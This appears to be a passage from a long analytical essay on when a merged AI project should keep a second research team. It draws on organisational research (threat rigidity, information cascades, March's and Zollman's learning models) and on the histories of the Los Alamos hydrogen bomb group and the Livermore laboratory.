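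Regular progress reviews may also do harm, since each team learns from them how close the other is to finishing. In the model, that knowledge raises the risk at every level of enmity shown in the table. But the model has no director who can delay a release and no second team that examines the winner's system, so the race ends when somebody finishes, and nobody can find a fault beforehand. The model is evidence about how rivalry affects caution, but not about how useful Team B's checks are or how long the team will last.

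### Do threatened organisations close ranks?

So far the director has responded to urgency by weighing chances and costs, but fear may also narrow what an organisation is willing to consider. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed this in a 1981 paper on *threat rigidity*. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the paper, a threatened individual, group or organisation takes in less information and concentrates control in fewer hands. It then tends to fall back on what it already does best, which in a merged AI project would usually mean Team A's method. The paper drew on earlier studies and had no new data.

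Later research supports parts of it. Stoker, Garretsen and Soudis (2019), in *Tightening the leash after a threat*, studied more than 20,000 managers in 980 organisations across 36 countries around the 2008 financial crisis. Managers became more directive, giving their staff less autonomy and checking on them more. The effect was stronger in manufacturing and in countries with strong hierarchies, but absent in the financial sector, where one might have expected the most alarm. The effect faded within one or two years, according to the University of Groningen, but a director could still close a team in that time that would be hard to rebuild.

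Research on company laboratories comes closer to the case of a second team. *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms’ R&D Dynamism* (2025) used a change in the law as a natural experiment. Courts in some American states had let companies stop former employees from joining a competitor if they would inevitably reveal trade secrets there. Fourteen states rejected this doctrine at different times between 1991 and 2015, which made it easier for staff to take their knowledge to rivals. Manufacturers in those states then changed their research and development less. The effect was larger for companies facing more competition and smaller for those with spare money. That fits the scarce-input hypothesis, since an organisation with spare resources can respond to a threat without giving up other work.

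Other researchers doubt that rigidity is the normal response. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* argues that established companies facing a new technology are often rational, active and innovative. Los Alamos in July 1944 also fits poorly with a simple version of the thesis. Its most familiar method had just failed for plutonium, and within two weeks the laboratory had moved most of its people to a much less familiar one. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed four decades of work on threat rigidity and found that researchers often used the theory without keeping to its assumptions. It called for clearer evidence on which threats cause rigidity and under what conditions, so the theory alone is a poor basis for predicting that a second team will be closed.

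Clark Gilbert, a management researcher, offered a way to reconcile some of these findings. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* summarises his argument that a sense of threat makes an organisation more willing to spend money but makes its routines more rigid. A frightened director might therefore double the project's budget and spend it all on Team A's method. Gilbert proposed putting the new work in a structurally separate unit, where people could treat the change as an opportunity. Camel had some of that separation in 1945, with its own staff and laboratories in California, although Los Alamos still set Camel's direction.

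## How agreement among leaders ends a second line of work

Agreement among leaders can end a second team even when the project has enough money and time. The leaders read the same reports, attend the same meetings and come to agree on which route is best. Once they all expect one team to succeed, they send it the new engineers, and ambitious people on the second team ask to move there. The second team then produces less, which looks like proof that its route was poor, and it can shrink to almost nothing without anybody deciding to close it.

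Even a fair-minded director can misread poor results from a team whose funding has been cut. Suppose Team B's route has a 50% chance of being good. With full funding, a good route would produce an encouraging result within a year 50% of the time, and a poor route 20% of the time. If the director cuts the team to a small group, those chances might fall to 15% and 5%. A year without an encouraging result should then lower the director's estimate that the route is good from 50% to 47%. A director who judges the small group as if it were still a full team would lower the estimate to 38%. After three such years, that director's estimate would be 20%, when the evidence supports 42%.

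### Agreement that rests on little evidence

Ten leaders who agree may have much less evidence between them than it seems. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, illustrates this with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns to draw three marbles in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. The first three all say "red". The fourth draws two blues and a red, but knows that the first person must have drawn at least two reds, so their two draws together contain at least as many reds as blues. The second announcement is further evidence for red. The third adds very little, because that person would probably have said "red" whatever they drew. So the fourth person says "red" too, and so do those who follow, for the same reason.

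Everyone in this example reasons well, but the whole group may be relying on what the first one or two people drew. Economists call this an *information cascade*. Zollman, a philosopher who studies how beliefs spread, reports that groups in laboratory experiments largely behave as the theory predicts. Some people do announce what their own marbles suggest, which helps those after them, but people also give too much weight to announcements made late in a cascade, which carry almost no new information. Similarly, the last few leaders to endorse Team A in a merged AI project might add almost no new information.

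Discussion does not reliably bring out facts that only some members of a group know. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student president. One candidate was clearly the best when all the facts were considered. When every student had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose that candidate. When the researchers divided the facts so that each student saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, fewer than a quarter of the groups did. The students could have assembled all the facts by talking, but they mostly discussed what they all knew.

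Later experiments support this result. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* and found that groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best option than fully informed groups. At a budget review, everyone will have seen Team A's test scores, but an odd failure that one engineer noticed in Team A's system may never come up.

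### March's model of a shared view

These experiments last an hour or so, but an organisation's beliefs build up over years. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated how this happens. His imaginary organisation has 50 members and a shared *code*, representing its rules, procedures and accepted beliefs. They have 30 statements to learn about, each either true or false. Each member starts with random opinions on some statements and none on the rest. The code starts empty.

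In each round, a member who disagrees with the code about a fact adopts the code's view with probability *p*₁. The code in turn moves towards the majority view of the members who are right about more facts than it is. If the members of this better-informed group who disagree with the code outnumber the rest of the group by *k*, the code changes with probability

1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*.

If *p*₂ is 0.5 and the margin is three, for example, the code has an 87.5% chance of changing. Members never test beliefs themselves. They copy the code, including its mistakes, and the code picks up both knowledge and mistakes from the better-informed members. Eventually everyone agrees about everything, rightly or wrongly, and learning stops.

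In March's averages over 80 runs per setting, members who learned quickly from the code agreed sooner but knew less at the end. They knew most when they learned slowly from the code and the code learned quickly from them, because the code can learn only from people who disagree with it. If members adopt the code's belief with probability *p*₁ = 0.9 each round, only 10% of dissenting beliefs last one round and 1% last two. If *p*₁ is 0.1, 90% last one round and 35% last ten, so a correct minority view has much longer to influence the code before its holders give it up.

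For any given average speed of learning, a mix of fast and slow learners did better than a group who all learned at the same speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners gained most of the knowledge. March pointed out that nobody therefore had an obvious personal reason to learn slowly. Team B's engineers are in a similar position, because they risk their careers on an unpopular route while the whole project benefits if they are right.

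New recruits can also sustain disagreement. In organisations whose members learned quickly, moderate staff turnover improved the code. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some differed from the code in useful ways. March warned that this would work much less well if the organisation hired people who already shared its views. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (Rodan, 2005) extended the simulation and also found that a little turnover offset the harm from fast learning. Letting members experiment helped too, but only up to a point, because people who are always experimenting throw away things they had already got right.

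Full agreement does the most damage when the world changes. March ran a version in which each fact had a 2% chance of reversing in each round. The code's accuracy rose at first, then fell to the level of chance because nobody was left who disagreed with it. Replacing 10% of the members each round prevented the collapse. *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* similarly finds, using a different model, that closely connected groups do little better than random choice in the long run if conditions change fast enough. Groups do better when they include small communities that make their own choices and exchange information with the rest only slowly.

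The size of March's effects is less certain than their direction. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models*, found that his published description did not fully match the program that produced his results. Slower learning cannot always be better, since members who never learned from the organizational code would never improve. March's members also have no test scores or similar feedback to correct them, whereas AI developers can at least run experiments.

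### Zollman's model of shared results

Scientists who run experiments can still agree too soon. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman, 2007) gives an example in which four medical researchers are choosing between an old treatment and a new one. They already understand the old treatment, so only work on the new one can show which is better. Each researcher works on whichever treatment seems more promising. The new treatment is in fact better, but the two researchers who try it both get mildly discouraging results.

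| Researcher | Belief that the new treatment is better | After seeing both results | After seeing only their own result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% | 33% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 49% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If the researchers share their results, all four end up less than 50% confident that the new treatment is better, and nobody works on it again. If they don't, D stays above 50% and runs another experiment, which may correct the mistake. Each discouraging result had a 40% chance even though the new treatment was better, so the chance of getting both was 16%.

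If the researchers wrongly favour the old treatment, the mistake lasts because they stop testing the new one, whereas further work will eventually correct them if they wrongly favour the new one. The wartime bomb project likewise produced no more evidence about the centrifuge after dropping it, and engineers elsewhere later showed that the machine could work.

Zollman then simulated small groups of scientists choosing between a method that works 50% of the time and one that works 50.1% of the time. In some groups everyone saw all the results, and in others the scientists sat in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. Across 10,000 runs of each arrangement, the rings settled on the better method more often but took much longer.

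He also compared fully connected groups of six with the most reliable six-person network. After disappointing results, about four times as many people switched methods in the fully connected groups. When only one person was still using the better method, the fully connected groups were almost three times as likely to have nobody using it in the next round. That one person is the model's nearest equivalent to a second team.

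The advantage of sharing less depends heavily on the simulation's settings. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better method worked 51% of the time, and it vanished at 52.5%. Larger groups had little to gain from sharing less, even when the methods were nearly equal. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better method in 99.12% of runs and took 20 rounds on average. The ring always found it but took 1,977 rounds, about a hundred times as long, and few projects would wait that long to remove a risk of less than 1%.

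Rosenstock and colleagues concluded that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning few researchers, little data in each round and little difference between the methods. A merged AI project could easily meet the first two conditions, with two teams and a handful of full-scale training runs. Nobody knows whether it would meet the third. One method might be so much safer than the other that a few tests would reveal it, or the two might differ only slightly in the chance of a rare fault.

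Even for hard problems, there are better remedies than limiting what researchers share. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend that some researchers keep working on the less promising theory, or that the group require a minimum amount of data before rejecting it. They also discuss a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which scientists sometimes try the method they think is worse. Limited communication gives better results when scientists do this 5% of the time, but full communication does better when they do it 35% of the time. A director who guaranteed Team B's funding for a fixed number of training runs could therefore let the teams share all their results without much risk of abandoning the better approach too early.

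Such a guarantee should have an end date, because arrangements that keep scientists working on different theories can also delay agreement on one that succeeds (Wu and O'Connor, 2022, *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*).

Experiments with people fit the models reasonably well. Zollman's 2025 review cites several in which volunteers searched for good solutions while seeing some of one another's results. Groups sometimes did better when members saw fewer of these results, because they tried a wider range of solutions. As in the simulations, variety helped mainly when the problem was hard.

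Researchers have only begun to run similar tests on AI agents. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) tested language models and simpler statistical agents on the same search task. Shorter communication paths produced higher total scores for the statistical agents and for language models with randomised starts, but not for language models in their default set-up. None of these results suggests that less communication helped. But the score added up earnings over the whole task, so it rewarded groups for finding a decent solution early. Zollman counted only whether a group ended up with the right answer, which is closer to what matters for a hidden fault.

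### The hydrogen bomb group at Los Alamos

For most of the 1940s, Los Alamos's leaders kept its hydrogen bomb team small. The bomb, then known as the *Super*, would get much of its energy from fusing light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. The team had the same director as the fission bomb programme and competed with it for physicists and calculating machines. It was not strictly a parallel team, because the Super was a different weapon and needed a fission bomb to ignite it.

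The physicist Edward Teller led the wartime work on the Super. *Norris Bradbury and Edward Teller* (Meade, 2018) quotes the official reason for including it, which was that its potential was too great for research to "be neglected completely". According to Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division, Teller would not do the work that everyone else had agreed on. The laboratory eventually let him pursue his own ideas with a small group outside the division.

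After the war, the new director, Norris Bradbury, gave priority to better fission bombs. Teller told *Time* magazine in February 1946 that the situation at Los Alamos was "catastrophic". But Bradbury had good reasons. In mid-1946 the country had only nine nuclear cores for implosion bombs, and scientists were leaving the laboratory as fast as they could. The armed forces had shown little interest in the Super and knew little about it.

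Nobody closed the hydrogen bomb programme, but it lacked computing time. Fitzpatrick (1998), in *Igniting the Light Elements*, a history of the programme, describes a small number of staff and outside advisers who carried on with the theory. The theoretical division completed one large calculation on its IBM punched-card machines in 1946 and two more in 1947. Then the laboratory began preparing to test new fission designs in the spring of 1948. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter of the same history, records that this work left no machine time for hydrogen bomb problems. By then the hydrogen bomb group was at best a backup, since it could not have finished without far more help.

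The tests went well, and the number of cores rose to about 50 in 1948. The shortage of fission bombs that had justified Bradbury's priorities was easing, but the priorities stayed much the same until an event outside the laboratory changed them.

On August 29, 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, then called for an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, disagreed because he thought the weapon would kill too many innocent people and had no military justification. Oppenheimer thought the growing stock of fission bombs was enough to defend the country. Strauss took his case to the White House through Admiral Sidney Souers, head of the National Security Council's staff. Souers recalled many years later that President Truman had known nothing about a possible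 hydrogen bomb until then. If he remembered correctly, the experts' low opinion of the Super had helped keep Truman, the only person who could overrule them, from learning that it was an option.

Truman asked Lilienthal and the secretaries of state and defense for advice. On January 31, 1950, they recommended going ahead. Lilienthal had signed the recommendation but wanted to explain his misgivings in person. Truman cut him off and approved it. General Omar Bradley, who had discussed the bomb with Truman several times that month, wrote that the president had already made up his mind. Bradley thought Truman had decided this way because he could not accept the risk that the Soviet Union would have the weapon and the United States would not.

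Bradbury put Los Alamos back on a six-day week and sped up testing. In 1951 an explosion in the Pacific ignited a small amount of fusion fuel. That year Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam also came up with a design that, unlike the original Super, could keep the fuel burning. A full-scale device worked in 1952, the year the government founded a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore.

Bradbury and the other leaders were right to doubt the original Super. The design could not work, and a larger group might simply have spent longer on it. Bethe also argued that a hydrogen bomb was impossible until somebody had built a fission bomb powerful enough to ignite it, so Bradbury's programme did some of the necessary groundwork. But a larger group might also have found the flaw sooner and started looking for a better design. The successful idea came about a year after Truman's decision, which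 suggests that the extra effort helped, though one case can't prove it.

In 1953 William Borden, who had worked for the congressional committee on atomic energy, accused Oppenheimer of essentially suspending the hydrogen bomb work from mid-1946 until Truman's decision. Meade, writing for Los Alamos, defends the laboratory and openly sides with Bradbury, but Fitzpatrick's evidence about staff and machines supports Meade on this point. The work continued, though it was badly short of both. Throughout that period, Los Alamos could truthfully have told an outsider that it had a hydrogen bomb programme.

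### How to tell whether the leaders are right

Leaders often agree because the evidence is good, as it was against the centrifuge in 1942, and a director who never acted on consensus would struggle to finish anything. But before closing Team B, the director can check how the leaders came to agree.

A director can ask leaders to write down their estimates, and the facts behind them, before they discuss the teams. In the marble example, people who showed their marbles instead of announcing a colour would soon find out what the group knew. If ten leaders separately favour Team A because of ten different experiments, that is strong support, but if all ten cite the same benchmark, it is closer to one piece of evidence. If their written estimates differ widely but converge during a meeting at which nobody offers a new fact, the director has learned more about how the meeting influenced the leaders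 than about the teams.

The director should also compare Team B's results with what a team of its size could have produced. Three years with few results are a good reason to close a well-funded team, but if the team had no computing time, like the hydrogen bomb group in early 1948, they mainly reflect its budget. Agreeing in advance how many training runs Team B will get and which results would count against its route keeps the leaders from changing the standard once they have a favourite.

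Some of the disagreement may be about values rather than evidence. Lilienthal's main objection to the hydrogen bomb was moral, and a successful test would not have answered it. Leaders of an AI project could likewise agree about what Team A's system can do but disagree about how much risk to accept. More data would not settle that disagreement, and a director who treated it as a technical question might end a useful argument too early.

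Many organisations try to guard against premature agreement by appointing a *devil's advocate* to argue against the majority. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared this with real disagreement in small discussion groups. A person who sincerely held the minority view stimulated more and better ideas than any of three versions of the devil's advocate. These were short laboratory discussions, so the difference may be smaller among experts who know a subject well. If the director closes Team B and asks someone from Team A to argue its case, the objections will probably be weaker than those of Team B's leader, who believes in the other route and has people who can test the objections. The director still has to allow for that leader's interest in keeping the team open.

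## How the Livermore laboratory survived its early failures

The hydrogen bomb dispute helped create a second American weapons laboratory, in Livermore, California. It opened in September 1952, and its first three nuclear tests failed. It still designs nuclear weapons, which makes it by far the longest-lived second team among these cases. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paid for both Livermore and its older rival, Los Alamos, and could have closed either, so together they fit the definition of a consolidated project.

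According to the records from 1954, the threat to Livermore after its third failure was milder than closure, though it could still have ended Livermore as a rival. The usual account is that the laboratory was lucky to escape being closed.

### An assistant that became a rival

Plans for a second laboratory met strong opposition, including from Oppenheimer and from Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman. Both later testified that they had changed their minds partly because a site and a group of able young physicists were already available, according to Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*. (Hacker was Livermore's own historian.)

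The site came from a failed project. In 1950 the AEC started building a giant particle accelerator at Livermore for Ernest Lawrence, to make nuclear materials in case foreign uranium ran out. Prospectors then found plenty of uranium in the American West, and new reactors were expected to make the same materials much more cheaply, so the AEC gave up on the accelerator in August 1952. The new laboratory's physicists came from Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley. They had impressed officials by measuring the temperature of burning fusion fuel in a Pacific test in 1951.

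Lawrence's proposal was also small. Herbert York, a former student of his who ran Livermore from the beginning, first planned for a staff of 81. In May 1952 the AEC's commissioners decided to ask only for instruments and component tests for the hydrogen bomb programme. The laboratory opened with 123 people and a projected budget of $600,000.

Livermore's official role was mainly to help Los Alamos, so it was not yet a parallel team. Opponents of a full-scale rival had less reason to fight a supporting laboratory housed in an old naval air station. But neither the AEC nor the University of California, which ran both laboratories under contract, paid much attention to formal mission statements, and Livermore was soon designing its own weapons.

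### Three failed tests

Livermore held its first two tests, Ruth and Ray, in Nevada in the spring of 1953. Edward Teller, who led weapon design at Livermore, was set on testing a device that used uranium hydride, according to Physics and History's *Oops, Livermore fizzles* (2020). Los Alamos had studied hydride bombs during World War II and abandoned the idea. Ruth and Ray each exploded with the force of only about 200 tons of TNT, and Ruth left part of its tower standing. Norris Bradbury, still the director of Los Alamos, asked where Livermore's new ideas were.

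The third test, Koon, took place in the Pacific in April 1954. The device was a hydrogen bomb the size of a railway car, and Livermore had to borrow a Los Alamos fission bomb to ignite it because the laboratory had no proven one of its own. Physics and History's *Koon* (2020) describes the design as a modified version of Teller's original Super, which he had returned to even though the newer Teller–Ulam design was known to work. Koon's yield was about 110 kilotons, roughly a tenth of what its designers expected. York cancelled Livermore's other test in the series, against Teller's wishes.

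Los Alamos also mispredicted a yield that spring. Its largest bomb, Bravo, was supposed to yield 4 to 8 megatons but yielded about 15, and the fallout burned people on inhabited islands. Its designers had assumed that lithium-7, a form of lithium, would be a much poorer fuel than it was. Because they had underestimated the yield rather than overestimated it, Los Alamos still had a working weapon, and its reputation suffered less than Livermore's did from Koon. Livermore did not catch the error in advance. It had no formal duty to review its rival's designs, and a second team can do little to catch a rival's errors unless someone asks it to look for them.

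### Who wanted to close it?

Physics and History reports that many influential people in Washington would gladly have closed Livermore after Koon, but it names none of them. The two critics it does name, Bradbury and Isidor Rabi, thought Livermore should play a supporting role to Los Alamos rather than close. Rabi was a physicist who chaired the General Advisory Committee, the AEC's panel of scientific advisers.

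Rabi's committee heard presentations from both laboratories in July 1954 and discussed Livermore in private on July 15. According to the minutes of the General Advisory Committee (1954), nobody in that discussion proposed closing the laboratory. James Fisk, of Bell Laboratories, and John von Neumann said Livermore had done a remarkable job of diagnosing why Koon had failed. They thought the laboratory had very capable people but was not making good use of them.

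The committee's complaints were about aims and management. Teller had talked about a 10,000-megaton bomb, which shocked one member because it would contaminate the earth. Rabi dismissed the idea as an advertising stunt. Von Neumann said that Livermore was defining its task as doing something riskier than Los Alamos, which left it without a real programme of its own. Rabi thought the main problem was that nobody was fully in charge, and that Livermore could become very effective if it "really had a director".

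In the minutes, Rabi also called the way Livermore had set the goals of its small-weapons programme "amateurish". Livermore had not studied how a war would be fought or what the planes and rockets would carry. Fisk thought the committee could endorse the programme anyway. *Physics and History* instead presents "amateurish" as Rabi's verdict on Livermore's part in the Pacific tests.

Rabi's letter to Lewis Strauss, now the AEC's chairman, followed on July 16. In it the General Advisory Committee praised Livermore's able staff and expressed "a certain concern with the program as a whole". The committee made no specific suggestions about the programme, but said a full-time director with firm authority might make it "more crisp" and help Livermore share the work better with Los Alamos.

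The letter alone would be weak evidence, because Strauss supported Teller and Rabi had reason to be tactful. The minutes are better evidence, because members kept them from the AEC's staff so that they could speak frankly, and had renewed that restriction the evening before. Rabi was also no friend of Livermore. Teller had testified against Oppenheimer that spring, and after visiting Los Alamos in the summer he wrote to a friend that Rabi was the worst of the hostile colleagues he met there. If Rabi had wanted to close Livermore, the private discussion was an obvious place to say so. However, the government deleted some passages before releasing the minutes, and people may have discussed closure elsewhere.

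Bradbury went further than Rabi and asked the AEC in a letter to give Los Alamos authority over Livermore in weapon design, remarking that "brilliant new ideas have not appeared". Physics and History does not date the letter, but it may be the one of September 22, 1954 listed in the *Notes for Chapter Eighteen*, part of the source notes to Gregg Herken's history Brotherhood of the Bomb.

The documents from that year add up to a good deal of criticism, but to no recorded plan for closure:

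| Date in 1954 | Who | What they wrote, asked for or discussed |
|---|---|---|
| April 22 | Livermore itself | The Pacific tests meant it had to reconsider its whole hydrogen bomb programme |
| April 29 | An AEC lawyer | How Berkeley had come to work on weapons |
| July 15 | General Advisory Committee, in private | Clearer aims, better management and a study by a subcommittee |
| July 16 | General Advisory Committee, to Strauss | Some thought about a full-time director |
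| Probably September 22 | Bradbury | Authority for Los Alamos over Livermore's weapon design |
| November 3–4 | General Advisory Committee | Whether some of the tests planned for 1955 duplicated others |

The lawyer's memo is the most suggestive item, because officials sometimes ask how a programme began when they are thinking of ending it. Physics and History reports that Rabi prompted an investigation of this kind. Hacker, however, cites the memo only as a source for Livermore's origins and does not link it to Rabi or to any threat to the laboratory.

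Bradbury's proposal was the greatest threat to Livermore as a second team. Livermore would have kept its buildings and most of its staff, but Los Alamos would have decided which designs it worked on, so by the tests in the first section it would no longer have had its own route. Rabi's wish for a clear division of work was less of a threat, but it would also have reduced direct competition.

The AEC showed no sign that it was about to close the laboratory. By the time Livermore's designs began to work, the laboratory's staff had grown to well over a thousand and its budget had doubled in a year to $14 million. Hacker concludes that the early failures had little effect on its growth. On September 2, 1954, about seven weeks after Rabi's letter, Lawrence told the AEC that he had asked York to take the title of director. Livermore was not on the agenda for the committee's next meeting, in November.

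### Plenty of money and material

Livermore could grow partly because it did not have to displace other work at Los Alamos, as a larger hydrogen bomb group would have in the late 1940s. By 1954 the weapons programme was expanding and new plants were producing much more nuclear material. The July letter described a change "from scarcity to relative abundance". Closing Livermore would have saved money, but Los Alamos was succeeding without that money.

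Test slots were still limited, and the two laboratories overlapped in their use of them. The AEC tentatively planned 12 explosions for the 1955 series in Nevada. In November General Kenneth Fields, who ran its military division, told the General Advisory Committee that three of them might duplicate one another, but that Bradbury and York had discussed it and thought all three were justified. Their agreement is not very reassuring, because each director stood to lose a test if he admitted it was unnecessary. Fisk raised the possible duplication again the next day and arranged to discuss it with Fields. The committee still generally favoured the programme.

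Rabi's advisers did not object to parallel work in principle. At the July meeting Eger Murphree, an oil company executive, argued for two or perhaps three simultaneous efforts to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, because the technology was too new to leave to one organisation. By November an AEC official thought a third approach would be hard to defend. Duplication was easier to accept when nobody yet knew how to do the job, but by 1954 Los Alamos knew how to make a hydrogen bomb. The committee cited the "altered" situation in hydrogen weapons as one reason for its concern about Livermore.

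### The rule against copying Los Alamos

In *Warhead politics*, a thesis on the two laboratories, the political scientist Sybil Francis (1995) asked why they took such different approaches when their missions were essentially identical. She cited as reasons military demand, congressional support for competition, Livermore's position as the second laboratory, and "an informal mandate against laboratory duplication".

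That last rule gave Livermore a reason to exist but also made it more likely to fail. Livermore could not easily justify developing a weapon similar to one for which Los Alamos already had a sound design, so it had to look for ideas that Los Alamos had rejected, neglected or considered too risky. Bradbury later described Livermore's role more modestly in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, saying that it had set out to do what Los Alamos "didn't have time to do". Von Neumann's description fits hydride bombs better than Bradbury's does, because Los Alamos had already spent time on them and lost interest.

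Failures in risky work are weaker evidence of incompetence than failures in routine work. Suppose a strong laboratory succeeds in 30% of tests of a risky design and a weak one in 10%. A reviewer who initially thinks a laboratory is equally likely to be strong or weak should, after three failures, put the chance that it is strong at 32%. For routine designs, the success rates might be 80% and 40%, and three failures would leave only a 4% chance. Livermore was testing riskier designs than Los Alamos, so judging both by the same success rate would have made Livermore's record look far worse than it was.

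Livermore was still partly to blame, because it chose its risks and went back to the Super after a better design had worked, which nobody had required it to do. Illness kept Lawrence, Teller and York away from much of the work in 1954, so two younger physicists, Harold Brown and John Foster, took over weapon design. Within a few months they told the staff that Livermore would abandon the direction Teller had set. If a second team is required to be different, somebody has to drop the differences that don't work.

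The rule also did not make Livermore fully independent. A Los Alamos bomb set off Koon, so a hidden fault in that bomb's design could have affected weapons from both laboratories.

### Customers outside the AEC

Livermore soon found customers of its own in the armed forces. The Army wanted nuclear shells small enough to fire from its guns. Teller, with Strauss's backing, did much to interest the Army in Livermore, and Francis notes his talent for matching his interests to those of possible sponsors. One of Livermore's approaches was *linear implosion*, which squeezes a long piece of plutonium into a critical shape, allowing a much slimmer weapon than a sphere does. Los Alamos and Rabi's committee both had doubts about it, and as late as December 1954 the committee called it "interesting but somewhat problematical". In March 1955, less than a year after Koon, Livermore's Tesla test succeeded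 in Nevada.

Unlike an adviser who believes in competition, a customer protects a second team because it wants what that team makes. The Army wanted a shell, and if Livermore offered a better one, closing Livermore would deprive the Army of it, whether or not the Army cared about having two weapons laboratories. Supporters of the F-35's second engine never had a customer like that, because either engine would do the same job.

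The military also gained bargaining power over both laboratories. In January 1958 Bradbury complained to the AEC that Los Alamos used to tell the armed forces what bombs they could have, but now received instructions from them. He feared that the laboratory would become a factory making whatever size and shape the customer wanted, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. In 1959 he wrote that some part of the Pentagon would welcome almost any new kind of nuclear weapon, particularly if it required a whole new weapons system. Bradbury was defending his own laboratory's freedom, but the problem was real, because both laboratories depended on the same customers and had a reason to encourage those customers to want more.

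Livermore also had supporters in Congress. In June 1957, when President Eisenhower was considering a ban on nuclear tests, Lawrence, Teller and their colleague Mark Mills testified to the joint congressional committee on atomic energy. Sterling Cole, a congressman on the committee, alerted Strauss to their testimony and their planned visit to the White House. The three scientists told Eisenhower that more testing could produce a "clean" hydrogen bomb with little fallout. Two days later, Eisenhower publicly predicted that an "absolutely clean bomb" was only a few years away.

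York, however, calculated that a clean bomb would weigh three to five times as much as a standard one, which made it far too heavy for the missiles then being planned. Access to Congress and the president could protect Livermore from opponents inside the AEC, but it also gave the laboratory a reason to make attractive promises to people who could not easily judge them. This episode came three years after Koon, so it is better evidence of Livermore's political strength by then than of what saved it in 1954.

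### Polaris

The Navy's Polaris missile gave Livermore a central place in the weapons programme. Polaris had to fit inside a submarine, so its warhead had to be powerful but unusually small and light. In the summer of 1956, at a Navy study of undersea warfare at Nobska, Massachusetts, Teller offered a much lighter warhead than planners had thought possible. A few days earlier, York had told the AEC that Livermore was close to developing a small hydrogen bomb. The design combined two ideas that had shown promise in recent Nevada tests. One was a small, egg-shaped fission bomb from Foster's division that would fit in a narrow nose cone. The other was a spherical second stage that was expected to double the yield for a given weight, though with much more fallout.

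Livermore won the job, and its W47 warhead went to sea on the first Polaris submarine in November 1960. The rule against duplication helped most here, because it had given Livermore a reason to work on the light, unusual designs that the Navy later needed. Polaris cannot explain why Livermore survived Koon, since Nobska came two years later. But it made the Navy depend on a laboratory that the AEC could probably have closed until then without much harm.

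The W47 also had a serious hidden fault in a safety device, a wire inside the fission bomb that was supposed to be pulled out when the warhead was armed. In some warheads corrosion made the wire brittle, and if it broke, the bomb would not explode properly. By some estimates, most warheads of one version would have failed if used at one point in the 1960s. The faulty warheads reached the submarines even though the country had two weapons laboratories throughout this time.

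By then the two laboratories were also dividing the work. Livermore had won a warhead contract for Titan, a long-range Air Force missile. In December 1958 senior staff from both laboratories met and agreed on changes to their weapon assignments. The laboratories still competed for new assignments, but once one had won, the government usually had no reason to pay the other to develop a finished warhead for the same job. Rabi got much of the division of labour he had asked for, although each laboratory kept the ability to do the other's work.

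### Review without nuclear tests

The end of the Cold War removed most of the demand for new warheads, and in 1992 the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing. A task force chaired by Robert Galvin of Motorola reviewed the Department of Energy's laboratories for the energy secretary. Its 1995 report, the Galvin report, recommended gradually moving most of Livermore's nuclear weapons work to the other weapons laboratories. Livermore would keep enough design expertise to provide independent review for several years, while the government worked out another way to get that review.

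The task force wanted to shrink Livermore to less than a backup and keep it for a time as a checker, as the first section defines those roles. This was the most explicit proposal to end Livermore's role as a full weapons laboratory, and it came four decades after the failures that supposedly almost closed the laboratory. Like Bradbury's request in 1954, the proposal would have kept Livermore open.

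President Clinton decided in September 1995 to keep all three weapons laboratories. (The third, Sandia, engineers the non-nuclear parts of weapons.) He linked the decision to the test ban he was seeking. When the government could still explode a sample weapon, a test could settle many arguments about whether a design worked. Without explosions, officials had to rely more on calculations, smaller experiments and the judgement of designers, so a second group of designers became more useful as a check. Politics probably helped too. Livermore was a large employer in California, which had 54 electoral votes, and Clinton faced re-election the following year.

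Clinton also ordered an annual assessment of the nuclear stockpile, and Congress wrote the process into law in 2002. Under section 2525 of title 50 of the US Code, the head of each weapons laboratory must assess the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons it is responsible for, and say whether an explosive test is needed to resolve any problem. Each must also use "red teams" that include experts from the other laboratories to review and challenge the laboratory's conclusions. The laboratory heads' reports go to the secretaries of energy and defense, then to the president and Congress.

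The law makes review by rival experts a regular duty, so a laboratory director cannot drop it just because everyone is confident that year. The law does not protect Livermore by name, but Sandia does not design the nuclear explosive itself, so if Livermore's designers left, the government would have to find other people able to challenge Los Alamos's designers. The requirement lasts until Congress votes to change or repeal it, whereas an outside sponsor can lose interest, as Congress did with the second F-35 engine.

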